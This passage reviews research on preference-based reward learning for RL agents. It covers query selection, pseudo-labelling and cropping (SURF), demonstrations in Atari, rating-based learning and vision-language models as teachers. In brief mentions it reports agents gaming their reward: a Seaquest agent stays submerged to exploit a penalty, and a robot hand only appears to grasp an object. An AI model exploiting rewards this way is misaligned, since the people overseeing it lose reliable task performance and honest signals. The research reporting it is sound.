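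The experiments used recorded behaviour from 12 tasks, including running robots, mazes and a robot hand twirling a pen. Each method was limited to 60 questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs, and a scripted teacher got roughly 5 to 15% of the answers wrong. The score was the log-likelihood that the reward model gave to 3,000 other comparisons, averaged over the course of the 60 questions. The table shows how much each method's score improved when questions were chosen for information gain instead of at random.

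| How the method represents uncertainty | Gain over random questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Bell curve fitted around one trained network (Laplace) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random sampling of the last layer's weights | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Randomly switching off parts of one network (dropout) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Choosing questions clearly helped the ordinary ensemble, the method most often used in practice. It did almost nothing for PreferenceEKF, and Zhou and Biyik conclude that its active and random versions perform about equally well. Both versions scored higher than the ensemble with chosen questions, the active one by 0.05 and the random one by about 0.04. For someone using an ensemble with random questions, switching to PreferenceEKF and keeping the questions random would have raised the score by about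 0.16, while keeping the ensemble and choosing the questions would have raised it by 0.12.

This counts against the idea that bad uncertainty estimates are the main obstacle. Dropout fits that idea, since earlier work had found its estimates poor, but PreferenceEKF doesn't. Its predicted probabilities were the best calibrated of the five by one of two standard measures, meaning that they came closest to the actual frequencies, yet it gained almost nothing from choosing its questions. Perhaps a method that learns a lot from any answer has less to gain from well-chosen questions. The same could be true of PEBBLE on the walker and the cheetah, where random questions were already enough.

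The rule for choosing questions also mattered. When Zhou and Biyik used disagreement or entropy instead of information gain, neither PreferenceEKF nor last-layer sampling did better than it did with random questions. Entropy was the weakest of the three rules overall, as one would expect when the teacher makes mistakes on close pairs.

Two further results make the gains look less useful in practice. When a crowd of human labellers gave the answers, none of the five methods benefited from choosing its questions. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the labellers wanted different things, which a single reward model cannot represent. When they trained policies on the learned reward models, the active versions of all five methods produced agents of similar quality, level with or slightly below agents trained on the true reward. Yet the reward models differed by as much as 0.25 on the log-likelihood score,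 so evidently a reward model can predict comparisons noticeably better without making the agent better at the task.

### Strange clips and old behaviour

Similarly, a robot that learns whether lying on its back is worth 1 or 5 improves its reward model, but only for a state that its policy will never visit.

Uncertainty-based rules may be especially likely to select such questions. Reward models' predictions tend to differ most on clips unlike any they have trained on, and many of those clips show something unusual, such as a robot with its legs tangled. The teacher's answer shows how bad the tangle is, which hardly matters if the agent never gets tangled again. Coverage sampling has a similar weakness, because at each step it adds the candidate farthest from those already chosen, which is often the strangest one left. This weakness could explain why coverage sampling didn't beat uniform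 sampling on Quadruped, although the experiment didn't test that explanation.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) identify a broader version of the problem in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that questions that improve the reward model overall may do little to help the policy currently learning from it. They therefore align the questions with the current policy and change how the agent replays its stored experience, so that the questions and the training concern the same behaviour. They report that this substantially reduces both the human feedback and the practice the agent needs.

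Drawing both clips at random from everything stored can leave few questions about the agent's current behaviour. Suppose an agent has taken 500,000 steps, and only the last 20,000, or 4%, reflect what it does now. About one pair in 600 will compare two current clips, so a batch of 140 questions will usually contain no such pair. Only about 11 of the 140 will include even one current clip. The older clips still teach the reward model to tell a fall from a step, but by this stage the agent needs a reward that distinguishes better ways of walking from worse ones.

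How much this matters in practice is less certain. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains agents for several teachers with conflicting aims, such as making a simulated cheetah run fast and making it save energy, and uses a separate reward model for each teacher. The method begins with the same kind of exploration stage as PEBBLE, which lasts 100,000 steps for the cheetah, and takes every later question from the clips recorded then. The teachers therefore never see what the agent has learned to do, and the questions they answer are about as far from the current policy as possible.

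The cheetah nevertheless achieved more than 90% of the return of agents trained on the teachers' true rewards, even when the teachers' aims were far apart. Questions about old behaviour therefore do little harm on some tasks. Exploration probably produced enough fast and slow movement for the teachers to show which they wanted. It may produce much less of the relevant behaviour when a robot arm has to close a drawer. Adikari and colleagues measured the correlation between the learned and true rewards' rankings of individual states, which was 0.95 for a one-legged hopper, 0.71 for the cheetah and 0.52 for the drawer. This is only weak evidence for that explanation, because the tasks differ in other ways too.

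### A rule that looks for likely winners

UBP2, the planning method that seeks out situations where its models are uncertain, has the best recent result for choosing questions. It also has its own rule for selecting comparisons, which gives each pair of clips a score. Each reward model predicts the probability that the first clip will win, and the score is the average of these probabilities plus their standard deviation. The program ranks candidate pairs from the whole replay buffer and sends the top 12 to 50 to the teacher, depending on the task.

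Five reward models illustrate the effect of this score:

| Predictions for the first clip | Average | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five give 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All five give 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Four give 1, one gives 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| All five give 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule favours pairs with a probable winner that one or two models dispute, whereas entropy would favour close calls. Nabail and colleagues say it prioritises clips with high predicted reward, but the formula contains only the difference between the two clips, so a bad clip paired with a terrible one can score as high as a good clip paired with a bad one. The score also depends on the order of the clips. Swapping them in the second row would turn the highest possible average into the lowest.

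Turning the rule off lowered UBP2's average success rate on ten Meta-World tasks from 76.1% to 69.3%, with the same number of comparisons. Removing any one of the planner's three uncertainty bonuses caused a smaller loss. Success fell on every task, but by very different amounts. It fell from 36.4% to 11.2% for sweeping a block into a hole, but only from 97.8% to 96.0% for closing a door, where the rule had little room to help. Without the sweeping task, the average loss would have been about 4.6 points instead of 6.8. The ablation used five runs per task, and results on the sweeping task varied widely between runs, so 4.6 points is the safer estimate of the rule's benefit.

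On some of the harder tasks, Nabail and colleagues also replaced their rule with disagreement and with entropy, and both did worse. The most striking case was opening a door, where the agent's success rate, averaged over training, was 70.7% with UBP2's rule, 68.9% with the rule turned off and 0.1% with entropy. Some of the entropy runs seem to have recovered by the end, but only after failing for most of training. One plausible reason is that until the robot arm touches the door, the two clips in most pairs are almost equally bad, and entropy favors such pairs. UBP2's rule would skip them and pick out the rare clip in which the arm made progress.

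### The length of the question

Adikari and colleagues also compared the effects of clip choice and clip length, using the cheetah and five runs of each version. They first scored ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and asked about those with the highest entropy. The resulting agents were consistently but only slightly ahead of agents trained with random questions. They then gave each teacher 300 comparisons, using clips of 50 steps, 35 steps or a single step. Agents with the shorter clips learned faster at first but stopped improving after about 200,000 steps, while those with 50-step clips overtook them and kept improving. They conclude that the amount of behaviour in each question matters much more than which clips it contains, and their method uses random questions by default.

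The comparison somewhat favours long clips, because it counts questions and not the teacher's time. A 50-step clip contains 50 times as much behaviour as a single step. *LEMUR* reports that its authors, acting as teachers themselves, each took just under half an hour to make 200 comparisons of 50-step clips. That is up to nine seconds per answer, about twice the time people needed for the shorter clips used in 2017. Choosing by entropy adds only computing time unless it also makes the questions harder to answer, so even a small gain may be worth having.

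## Learning from behaviour nobody has labelled

The teacher sees very little of an agent's behaviour, however well the agent chooses its questions. PEBBLE trains its policy on all of the agent's behaviour, but trains its reward model only on the labelled clips. Semi-supervised learning, one of the approaches on the 2016 list, aims to use the unlabelled behaviour to improve the reward model.

### Reward in some settings but not others

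Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced the first practical algorithm for semi-supervised reinforcement learning in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*. They credit the idea to the 2016 texts but use the term in its second sense, where the agent can see the reward in some settings but not in others. For example, engineers can score a self-driving car on a closed course but not on every public road, although good driving means the same thing on both.

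Their method, S3G, has three steps:

1. The agent trains with ordinary reinforcement learning where the reward is visible. A bonus for unpredictable actions keeps its behaviour varied.
2. The program records runs of the trained policy, to serve as examples of success.
3. In the settings without rewards, the program alternates between two updates. One changes a reward model so that the recorded runs score well compared with the agent's current runs. The other trains the policy on that reward model.

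The third step is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. These usually come from a human expert, but here they come from the agent itself. The method assumes that the probability of a run τ is exp(R(τ))/Z, where R(τ) is its total reward, and looks for the R that makes the demonstrations most probable. Z is a sum over all possible runs, which nobody can compute. The program estimates it from a sample that includes the agent's unlabelled runs, so those runs affect the learned reward.

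Finn and colleagues tested S3G on four simulated tasks. The table gives success rates over a range that includes both kinds of setting.

| Task | Reward visible | Reward missing | Trained only where reward was visible | S3G | True reward everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering around an obstacle | Height 0.2 | Height 0.5 | 65% | 79% | 36% |
| Reaching with a two-link arm | Lighter arms | Up to 100 times heavier | 75% | 98% | 80% |
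| Reaching, with a camera image | Fewer target positions | Wider range | 69% | 92% | 100% |
| Cheetah jumping a wall | 0.2 metres | 0.5 metres | 56% | 79% | 86% |

S3G scored between 14 and 23 points higher than the agent that ignored the unlabelled settings. Some of this gain could come from practising in the harder settings. To check, the researchers trained another agent in those settings with a reward model fitted directly to the visible rewards. It succeeded 29% of the time with the obstacle, 60% with the arm and 73% with the wall, well below S3G on the first two and slightly below it on the third. Using unlabelled runs to learn the reward therefore helped as well. S3G also beat an agent trained on the true reward in two tasks, probably because the learned reward gave more useful guidance in a limited number of runs.

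However, the labels were not very scarce. Each task had 200 to 600 runs with rewards and 300 to 1,400 without, so 16 to 45% of the runs had labels. The method also needs an agent that has already mastered the labelled settings. If only one random episode in a hundred had a reward label, the method would have few successes to imitate.

### What unlabelled examples can teach

Semi-supervised learning has worked well for classifying images. Suppose a program has ten labelled photographs of cats and dogs and 10,000 unlabelled ones. It can use the unlabelled photographs in two ways. Consistency training shifts or blurs a photograph slightly and penalises the classifier if its answer changes. Self-labelling takes an answer to which the classifier assigns a very high probability and trains on it as if it were a real label, called a pseudo-label. Both methods push the boundary between cats and dogs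 away from crowded regions, where it would separate many similar photographs, and into the gaps between clusters.

Using unlabelled clips to train a reward model assumes that similar behaviour usually deserves a similar judgment. Even if that is true, the clips can only show which kinds of behaviour belong together, and the model needs labels to learn which kind the teacher prefers. For example, the same unlabelled clips could be used whether the teacher wants a robot to run forwards or backwards.

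The assumption of a gap is more doubtful for comparisons. The boundary between "A is better" and "B is better" lies where the two clips are equally good. If a program draws both clips independently from the same store, the difference in their true rewards is more likely to be near zero than near any other value, whatever the distribution of rewards. The boundary therefore runs through the region where pairs are most concentrated.

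### A failure in Atari

Ibarz and colleagues tried semi-supervised learning in their 2018 Atari experiments, since every frame the agent sees is an unlabelled example for the reward model. They chose mean teacher, a leading technique developed by Antti Tarvainen and Harri Valpola, which keeps two copies of a network. The first copy learns from the labels and is also penalised when its output on an altered unlabelled example differs from the second copy's. The second copy's weights are a running average of the first's, which makes its outputs steadier.

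Mean teacher hardly reduced the number of labels the reward model needed, and it made training less stable. Ibarz and colleagues list it among their unsuccessful ideas without reporting scores. They suggest that the technique may not suit Atari's graphics, or that reward learning may not suit semi-supervised methods, perhaps because the reward can change abruptly when the picture hardly changes. In Pong, a ball that touches the paddle and one that just misses it differ by a few pixels, but a miss loses a point. Consistency training pushes the reward model to treat such frames alike.

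They also tried to reuse what other networks had learned about images. The policy network trains on far more frames than the teacher judges, so its features might help the reward model. But sharing weights between the two networks, or copying them from the policy to the reward model, destabilised training. Using parts of a network trained on photographs saved a few labels in some games.

### SURF: confident guesses and cropped clips

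*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) had much more success with simulated robots. Its method, also called SURF, changes how PEBBLE's reward model trains and keeps the rest of PEBBLE the same. For every pair of clips the teacher compares, the program draws 10 unlabelled pairs from the replay buffer, or 100 if the feedback budget is below 1,000 comparisons. The reward model predicts a winner for each pair, and the program keeps the prediction as a pseudo-label only if the model assigns that winner a probability p above a threshold τ.

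The reward model then minimises

loss = L(labelled pair, teacher's answer) + λ · L(unlabelled pair, pseudo-label) · 1[p > τ].

L is the cross-entropy loss, and the last factor is 1 if the prediction passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. The weight λ is 1 in the main experiments. The threshold is 0.999 for opening a window, sweeping a block into a hole and making a cheetah run, and 0.99 for the other tasks. The table shows which pseudo-labels pass the threshold.

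| Difference in predicted total reward | p | Kept at 0.95 | Kept at 0.99 | Kept at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | No | No | No |
| 4 | 0.982 | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | 0.993 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 8 | 0.9997 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Image classifiers commonly use a confidence threshold of 0.95. On the walker, SURF worked about equally well with thresholds of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999 but did worse with 0.95. Park and colleagues suggest that the threshold needs to be higher because a comparison has only two possible answers. Random guessing gives each answer a probability of 50%, compared with 10% when there are ten classes.

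A single pseudo-label has little effect on the reward model. Its gradient with respect to the predicted rewards is proportional to the probability the model gives the other answer, which is below 0.01 when τ is 0.99. If the teacher contradicts a prediction made with 99% confidence, the gradient is about a hundred times as large. Pseudo-labels can still matter because they are numerous, and because SURF assigns them to whole clips and then trains on shortened versions, about which the model may be less certain.

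The второй part of the method, temporal cropping, shortens the clips in both labelled and unlabelled pairs. Suppose the teacher prefers clip A to clip B, and both are 60 steps long. The program picks a length between 45 and 55 steps, say 50, and a separate starting point for each clip. It might keep steps 4 to 53 of A and steps 9 to 58 of B, with A still marked as preferred. The cropped clips must be the same length because the model adds up the rewards in each, so a longer clip could win just by being longer.

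One comparison can produce 1,441 different cropped pairs. They overlap heavily, so they give far less information than 1,441 separate answers, but they make it harder for the model to memorise particular clips. Cropping can also make a label wrong. If the teacher rejected B because the robot fell over at step 59, the crop above leaves out the fall but keeps the label, so the model learns to give normal walking a lower reward.

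### Results with the same number of labels

Park and colleagues compared SURF with PEBBLE using equal amounts of feedback, a scripted teacher and five runs per task. This comparison resembles the second of the 2016 proposal's tests, which measures gains from unlabelled data. SURF did better than PEBBLE on all of the six Meta-World tasks they used, and on four it matched SAC trained on the true reward.

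SURF's advantage over PEBBLE was clearest on the window-opening task. With 400 comparisons, SURF succeeded almost every time and PEBBLE about half the time. The PEBBLE paper reports similar success with 2,500 comparisons, about six times as many. However, that result comes from separate experiments and does not show how PEBBLE would do with, for example, 1,000 comparisons.

An ablation on the walker with 100 comparisons tested SURF's two parts, pseudo-labels and cropping, separately and together. Pseudo-labels alone made the agent learn faster and finish with a clearly higher score. Cropping helped with or without pseudo-labels, and the combination did best. The same pattern appeared in the window task and in a hammering task with 10,000 comparisons. SURF also beat PEBBLE on the walker at all four budgets tested (50, 100, 200 and 400 comparisons), with the largest margins at 50 and 100.

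Multiplying the walker's state by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2 helped less than cropping, and adding random noise made the agent perform worse than PEBBLE. Combining either method with cropping worked no better than cropping alone.

SURF also worked when the agent received camera images instead of joint angles and speeds. It improved on PEBBLE in three locomotion tasks, and on the walker, with only 200 comparisons, it came close to the performance of an agent trained on the true reward. For two of the three tasks, including the walker, Park and colleagues cut the weight of the pseudo-labels to 0.1. They did not test pseudo-labelling and cropping separately on images, so cropping may account for much of the improvement.

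### Tests by other researchers

Hu and colleagues ran SURF's released code alongside PEBBLE and their own method, QPA, which collects labels on the agent's recent behaviour. The table gives 10 of their 15 combinations of task and budget. The door and drawer rows show success rates, and the others show returns.

| Task | Comparisons | True reward | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 60 | 949 | 205 | 544 | 672 |
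| Walker, walking | 100 | 949 | 389 | 611 | 803 |
| Walker, walking | 150 | 949 | 571 | 830 | 862 |
| Cheetah, running | 60 | 812 | 301 | 379 | 529 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 812 | 521 | 462 | 653 |
| Quadruped, running | 600 | 660 | 167 | 342 | 404 |
| Quadruped, running | 1,000 | 660 | 410 | 431 | 496 |
| Unlocking a door | 2,000 | 100% | 74% | 51% | 80% |
| Opening a drawer | 3,000 | 92% | 58% | 47% | 65% |
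| Opening a door | 3,000 | 100% | 80% | 50% | 84% |

SURF beat PEBBLE in nine of the 15 combinations. In the walker results, SURF with 60 comparisons did almost as well as PEBBLE with 150, which confirms that SURF saves labels. But SURF did worse than PEBBLE on all three Meta-World tasks. Success rates on those tasks varied by about 40 points between runs, so the experiment shows no benefit there but does not prove that SURF does harm.

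Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, got similar results, although they used the feedback budgets from the SURF paper. On a scale where 1 equals training on the true reward, SURF averaged 0.55 on three locomotion tasks, compared with 0.48 for PEBBLE. On six Meta-World tasks, both averaged 0.56. Other researchers have therefore reproduced SURF's advantage on the walker but not with the robot arm.

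QPA beat SURF in all 15 combinations without any pseudo-labels, so pseudo-labels are not necessary for results at SURF's level. QPA kept cropping and used it more heavily, with 20 cropped versions of each comparison. It also changes which clips the teacher compares and which experience the agent replays, so its better results don't show that pseudo-labels are useless.

Comparisons between SURF and the newest methods are incomplete. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), which combines a learned reward with prior knowledge of the task, includes a version built on SURF. The main experiments in *PB²* (2025) and *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) use PEBBLE and some of its other successors as baselines, but not SURF.

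### Why it worked on robots and failed in Atari

The two experiments differ in several ways, including their inputs. The walker's state consists of 24 numbers, while the Atari reward model receives four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and has to learn to interpret images. But SURF succeeded with camera images, which suggests that image input alone does not explain the failure.

Tasks also differ in how often they give rewards. A walking robot earns some reward at almost every step, so cropping the clips in a pair seldom changes which is better. In Montezuma's Revenge, many pairs of clips contain no reward, so the correct label is a tie. SURF's pseudo-labels cannot represent ties because they always mark one clip as better.

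SURF also trains only on unlabelled pairs for which the model confidently predicts a winner, whereas mean teacher trains the model to give consistent outputs even where its predictions are uncertain. SURF helped the walker most with 50 or 100 labels. The Atari agents had between 1,100 and 6,800 labels, although their problem was also harder to learn.

*STRAPPER* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on the role of the technique. It added four semi-supervised methods to PEBBLE, all with numerical states as input. One was pseudo-labelling, as in SURF, and the other three relied on consistency. With three runs per task, all four improved walking in the Walker and the Quadruped. The consistency methods did at least as well as pseudo-labelling there, but they did poorly at opening a window and pressing a button. Consistency can therefore fail even when the inputs are not images,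 which supports the second explanation from 2018.

Kang and colleagues blame what they call the similarity trap. People prefer a car that drives smoothly to one that drives a little crookedly. If the smooth car also fails to avoid a pedestrian, the preference reverses, even though most of the clip is unchanged. The same problem arises when a robot arm narrowly misses a handle. Walking is less affected, because a slightly different step rarely ruins a walk.

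The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. The consistency methods multiplied the states by random numbers between 0.995 and 1.005, which moves a coordinate of 60 centimetres by at most 3 millimetres. That would change which clip in a pair was better only if the two were extremely close.

Their remedy discourages cautious answers by subtracting from the loss the error the model would make if the label belonged to an unrelated pair. A model that always answers 50:50 has a loss of 0.69 on both terms, so its net loss is zero. A model that is right with 99% confidence has a loss of 0.01 on the real label and an average of about 2.3 on unrelated ones, so its net loss is lower, at about -2.3. The change made consistency training competitive with or better than SURF on robot-arm tasks, but it lowered performance on locomotion. No single way of using unlabelled clips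 performed best on both kinds of task.

### When a confident guess is wrong

A threshold removes uncertain pseudo-labels, but a reward model can be confident in a wrong prediction. Suppose that in every comparison so far, the faster robot won, and all the robots were upright. The reward model learns to reward speed and learns nothing about posture. The agent then learns to slide quickly on its back. If the model predicts a total reward of 10 for a sliding clip and 2 for a slow walk, the difference of 8 passes even the 0.999 threshold. The pseudo-label marks the sliding clip as better, and training on it increases the difference.

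The mistake may also become harder to find, because SURF shows the teacher pairs on which its three reward models disagree. If pseudo-labels train all three to reward sliding, their predictions converge and the teacher is less likely to see a sliding clip. SURF limits this risk by recomputing pseudo-labels at every training step, so a wrong one disappears as soon as the model changes its prediction. The teacher also keeps judging new behaviour, and one answer against sliding affects the models much more than one pseudo-label in its favour.

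Keeping uncertain guesses can cause a different problem. Kang and colleagues point out that an early reward model may rate a fatal mistake and a near-identical success as equal. The next model trains on that tie, which makes the difference even harder to learn. SURF's threshold would discard the pair, which avoids the false tie but doesn't help the model learn the difference. In both cases, unlabelled clips help most where the reward model was already good.

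*PerSPL* (2026), a method for learning individual users' preferences, takes several precautions against this. The first round of training uses only real comparisons. In each later round, the program holds a set of pseudo-labels fixed while it trains a new reward model on real and pseudo-labelled pairs, then replaces the whole set. Every round starts from random weights, so an old mistake can survive only through the pseudo-labels. The program also calibrates the predicted rewards for each user using only real comparisons, so the model's guesses are not checked against other guesses.

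### Using unlabelled behaviour without guessing labels

REED avoids wrong pseudo-labels because its extra task is to predict the next state, which the replay buffer already contains. In *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the network trains on this task before the program chooses its questions, so it has already learned from the agent's newest behaviour. In Metcalf and colleagues' tests, REED did consistently better than SURF on locomotion and was among the best methods with the robot arm, especially with few comparisons.

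Verma and Metcalf use unlabelled behaviour to work out which steps in a clip should get credit for its reward. They train a model on the agent's experience to predict future states, and measure how much attention it gives each step of a clip. They then train the reward model to divide a clip's predicted total reward in the same proportions. If the predicted total is 10 and four steps receive 10%, 20%, 60% and 10% of the attention, their target rewards are 1, 2, 6 and 1. This assumes that the steps most useful for prediction are also the ones that matter to the teacher.

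The method averaged 0.66 on the Meta-World tasks and 0.59 on locomotion, better than PEBBLE and SURF. Spreading the reward evenly over the clip gave results similar to PEBBLE's, so the choice of steps seems to matter. Adding SURF brought no real gain, perhaps because both methods compensate for the same shortage of labels. When Verma and Metcalf gave the attention targets so much weight that the teacher's answers no longer counted, the agent learned nothing.

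## Adding demonstrations and cheaper signals

Pseudo-labels and predictions of the next state help an agent learn more from a teacher's answers, but they add no new information about what the teacher wants. According to the 2016 texts, agents would also use frequent signals that take little effort to give, such as the press of a button. Later experiments have added recordings of people doing the task, ratings of single clips and feedback from AI models.

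### Showing as well as judging

In their main experiment, Ibarz and colleagues gave Atari agents both comparisons and recordings of an expert game tester playing. Recordings ease the cold-start problem and can carry far more information than comparisons. A person who answers 750 comparisons an hour supplies at most 750 bits. A player who chooses among 18 actions 15 times a second could in principle supply 225,000 bits an hour, but the real figure is far lower because most of those choices are predictable.

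The tester played three to nine episodes of each game, which took between 12 and 84 minutes. Training then had four stages:

1. The agent learns to imitate the tester. A penalty pushes its estimated value for the tester's action above that of every other action by a fixed margin.
2. The imitating agent plays, and the teacher compares the first 500 pairs of clips.
3. In some runs, the program also pairs each of those 1,000 clips with a random clip from the recordings and marks the recording as better. These automatic labels cost the teacher nothing.
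4. The reward model trains on all the labels, and the usual loop of practice and comparisons begins. The recordings stay in the replay buffer for good.

The experiment trained agents on nine games for 50 million steps each. Three games, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, were new to this line of work, and the researchers chose them because they are hard to explore. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, and the reduced ones had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. In most runs, a scripted teacher judged the comparisons.

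Agents trained only on comparisons made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. Points are rare in both games, and an agent that starts with random moves hardly ever earns any. The teacher judges two clips without points as a tie, so the comparisons contain almost no information and the reward model never learns what to reward. Imitating demonstrations gets the agent to places where it can earn points, and the clips then begin to differ.

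Recordings also helped greatly in Hero and Qbert. In Qbert, 1,133 comparisons with recordings produced a better agent than 6,800 without them. A fifth of the recordings, typically a single episode, made a significant difference, and half of them worked about as well as the full set.

About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. But in Private Eye, adding comparisons made the imitating agent much worse unless it also had automatic labels. One likely reason is that most of the teacher's answers in that game were ties, while automatic labels are never ties.

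Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, where the tester averaged only 641 points and agents trained without demonstrations reached 1,600 with the full schedule. The imitation penalty kept pulling the agent back towards the tester's choices. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually removed the penalty, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Automatic labels have the same weakness because they assume that the person always plays better than the agent. They lowered scores in Breakout, where the tester never used the strategy of tunnelling behind the wall.

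Imitation was also brittle. At one point, the program blanked out the on-screen score slightly differently in the recordings than in the agent's own frames. This mismatch cut the agent's scores to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations.

### Nine hours of answers

A teacher making 750 comparisons an hour needs about nine hours to make 6,800. These comparisons cover at most 340,000 steps, or 0.7% of the agent's experience. Recording the demonstrations takes another 12 to 84 minutes, enough time for 145 to 1,050 more comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues report that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance, so recording them was worth the time on most games.

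The next table compares the agents that had 6,800 comparisons, recordings and automatic labels with agents that had the same recordings but saw the true reward at every step.

| Game | Tester's average | Learned reward | True reward | Learned as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 | 79% |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 | 27% |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 | 62% |
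| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 | 33% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 | 65% |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 | higher |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 | 122% |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 | 64% |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 | 4% |

In most of the games, the agents failed the first of the 2016 tests, which was to reach near-full performance from few labels. Agents trained with the learned reward did better than those trained with the true reward in Pong and Private Eye and came fairly close in BeamRider, but they reached only a third of the true-reward score in Hero, about a quarter in Breakout and almost nothing in Seaquest.

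Part of the gap has causes other than the scarcity of labels. In Seaquest, the game normally ends if the submarine doesn't surface, but these experiments, like those in 2017, used a small penalty instead. The agent could earn more than the penalty by staying down and shooting for longer, so it never learned to surface, with or without demonstrations. Breakout scores depend heavily on whether an agent happens to discover tunnelling, and vary a great deal between runs.

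### Rating one clip at a time

A teacher can also give more information per answer. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) proposed R4 in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*. In this method, the teacher watches one clip and rates it on a scale, such as bad, neutral or good.

To train the reward model, R4 draws one clip from each rating class, predicts each clip's total reward and ranks the predictions. The loss is the average squared difference between rank and rating. Suppose three clips have ratings of 0, 1 and 2, and the model predicts totals of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5. Their ranks are 1, 0 and 2, so the loss is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67. The loss is zero when the order is right, regardless of the distances between the totals. Because ordinary ranks change in jumps, they provide no useful gradient for training a neural network, so R4 uses a smoothed version.

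RbRL, an earlier method by White and colleagues, sets a fixed range of total reward for each rating and pushes every clip's predicted total towards the middle of its range. R4 lets the model predict different totals for two clips rated "good". Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if the ratings contain no mistakes, the reward functions that minimise R4's loss are exactly those that put clips with different ratings in the right order.

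They then tested R4 on six simulated robot tasks against RbRL and three methods that use comparisons. A scripted teacher gave each method the same number of answers. The table shows returns at the end of training, averaged over five runs.

| Task | R4 | RbRL | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 737 | 77 | 246 | 367 | 627 |
| Walker, standing | 594 | 239 | 154 | 293 | 215 |
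| Cheetah, running | 748 | 111 | 464 | 496 | 502 |
| Quadruped, walking | 501 | 438 | 107 | 142 | 59 |
| Quadruped, running | 451 | 467 | 215 | 120 | 63 |
| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

R4 beat all three comparison methods on every task. RbRL also learned from ratings but came last on two of the tasks, so ratings don't guarantee a good result. The baselines' relative performance also varied between experiments. QPA beat SURF in all 15 of Hu and colleagues' tests but fell well behind it on three of these six tasks.

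The fairness of the test depends on whether feedback is measured in viewing time or in bits. The teacher has to watch two clips to make a comparison but only one to give a rating, so the comparison methods had twice as much viewing time. By that measure, the table understates R4's advantage. But the scripted teacher sorted clips into as many as 17 classes at the start of training and usually ten later on. A choice among ten classes can carry 3.3 bits, and one among 17 about four, while a comparison can carry only one, so R4 had three or four times as much feedback in bits. A hundred ratings also put nearly all of the 4,950 possible pairs of clips in order, while a hundred comparisons directly order only a hundred pairs.

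The scripted teacher also used the same boundaries for every clip within each phase of training, which people don't do. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons in 2017 because people's scores were inconsistent. In a study with eight participants, Kharyal and colleagues found that people used between four and 12 classes and often gave different ratings to clips with similar true rewards. With 100 ratings per person, R4 still clearly beat RbRL on both tasks, and on one of them the agents did only slightly worse than with simulated ratings. The participants also found the work easy. But the study did not test a comparison-based method, so it doesn't show whether ratings or comparisons make better use of people's time.

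A better-fitting reward model again did not guarantee a better agent. On the cheetah task, PEBBLE's learned reward ranked whole runs in much closer agreement with the true reward than R4's did (0.88 versus 0.60, where 1 is perfect), but R4's agent scored higher, 748 to 464.

### Models as teachers

An AI model that can interpret images can compare them in place of a person. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave Gemini Pro two images of a simulated scene and a sentence describing the goal, such as bringing a cube closer to a hole. The model first described how well each image met the goal, then reported which was better or that there was no difference. The researchers dropped the pairs for which it reported no difference and trained a reward model on the rest, using PEBBLE's training loop.

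On six of seven tasks, the agents did at least as well as agents trained on comparisons from the true reward. The exception was folding a cloth, for which the researchers had already switched to GPT-4V because Gemini Pro did poorly. On sweeping a cube into a hole, the model's labels worked better than labels based on the benchmark's true reward. That reward includes points for grasping the cube, which the task does not require and the sentence describing the task did not mention.

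The researchers also asked the model for a score between 0 and 1 instead of a comparison, and this did worse on all seven tasks. In the drawer-opening task, most of the scores were probably zero, and the reward model learned to predict zero everywhere. However, *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) finds that asking such models for ratings works better than asking for comparisons, so it remains unsettled which to ask for.

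For the robot-arm tasks, Wang and colleagues made the arm invisible in the images so that the model could focus on the objects. This also rules out the trick from 2017, in which a robot hand only appeared to grasp an object. The result therefore provides little evidence about the fourth of the 2016 tests, whether an agent resists an easily obtained signal that it can manipulate.

The labels contain many mistakes. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) reports error rates of 20 to 30% on some tasks. In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several models on ten tasks, including robot-arm tasks and four in the game Minecraft. They asked 100 questions per task, and guessing would be right half the time.

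| Model | Average accuracy | Worst task | Best task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82% | 70% | 91% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 68% | 60% | 81% |
| Phi-3.5 Vision | 67% | 52% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 63% | 50% | 76% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51% | 50% | 54% |

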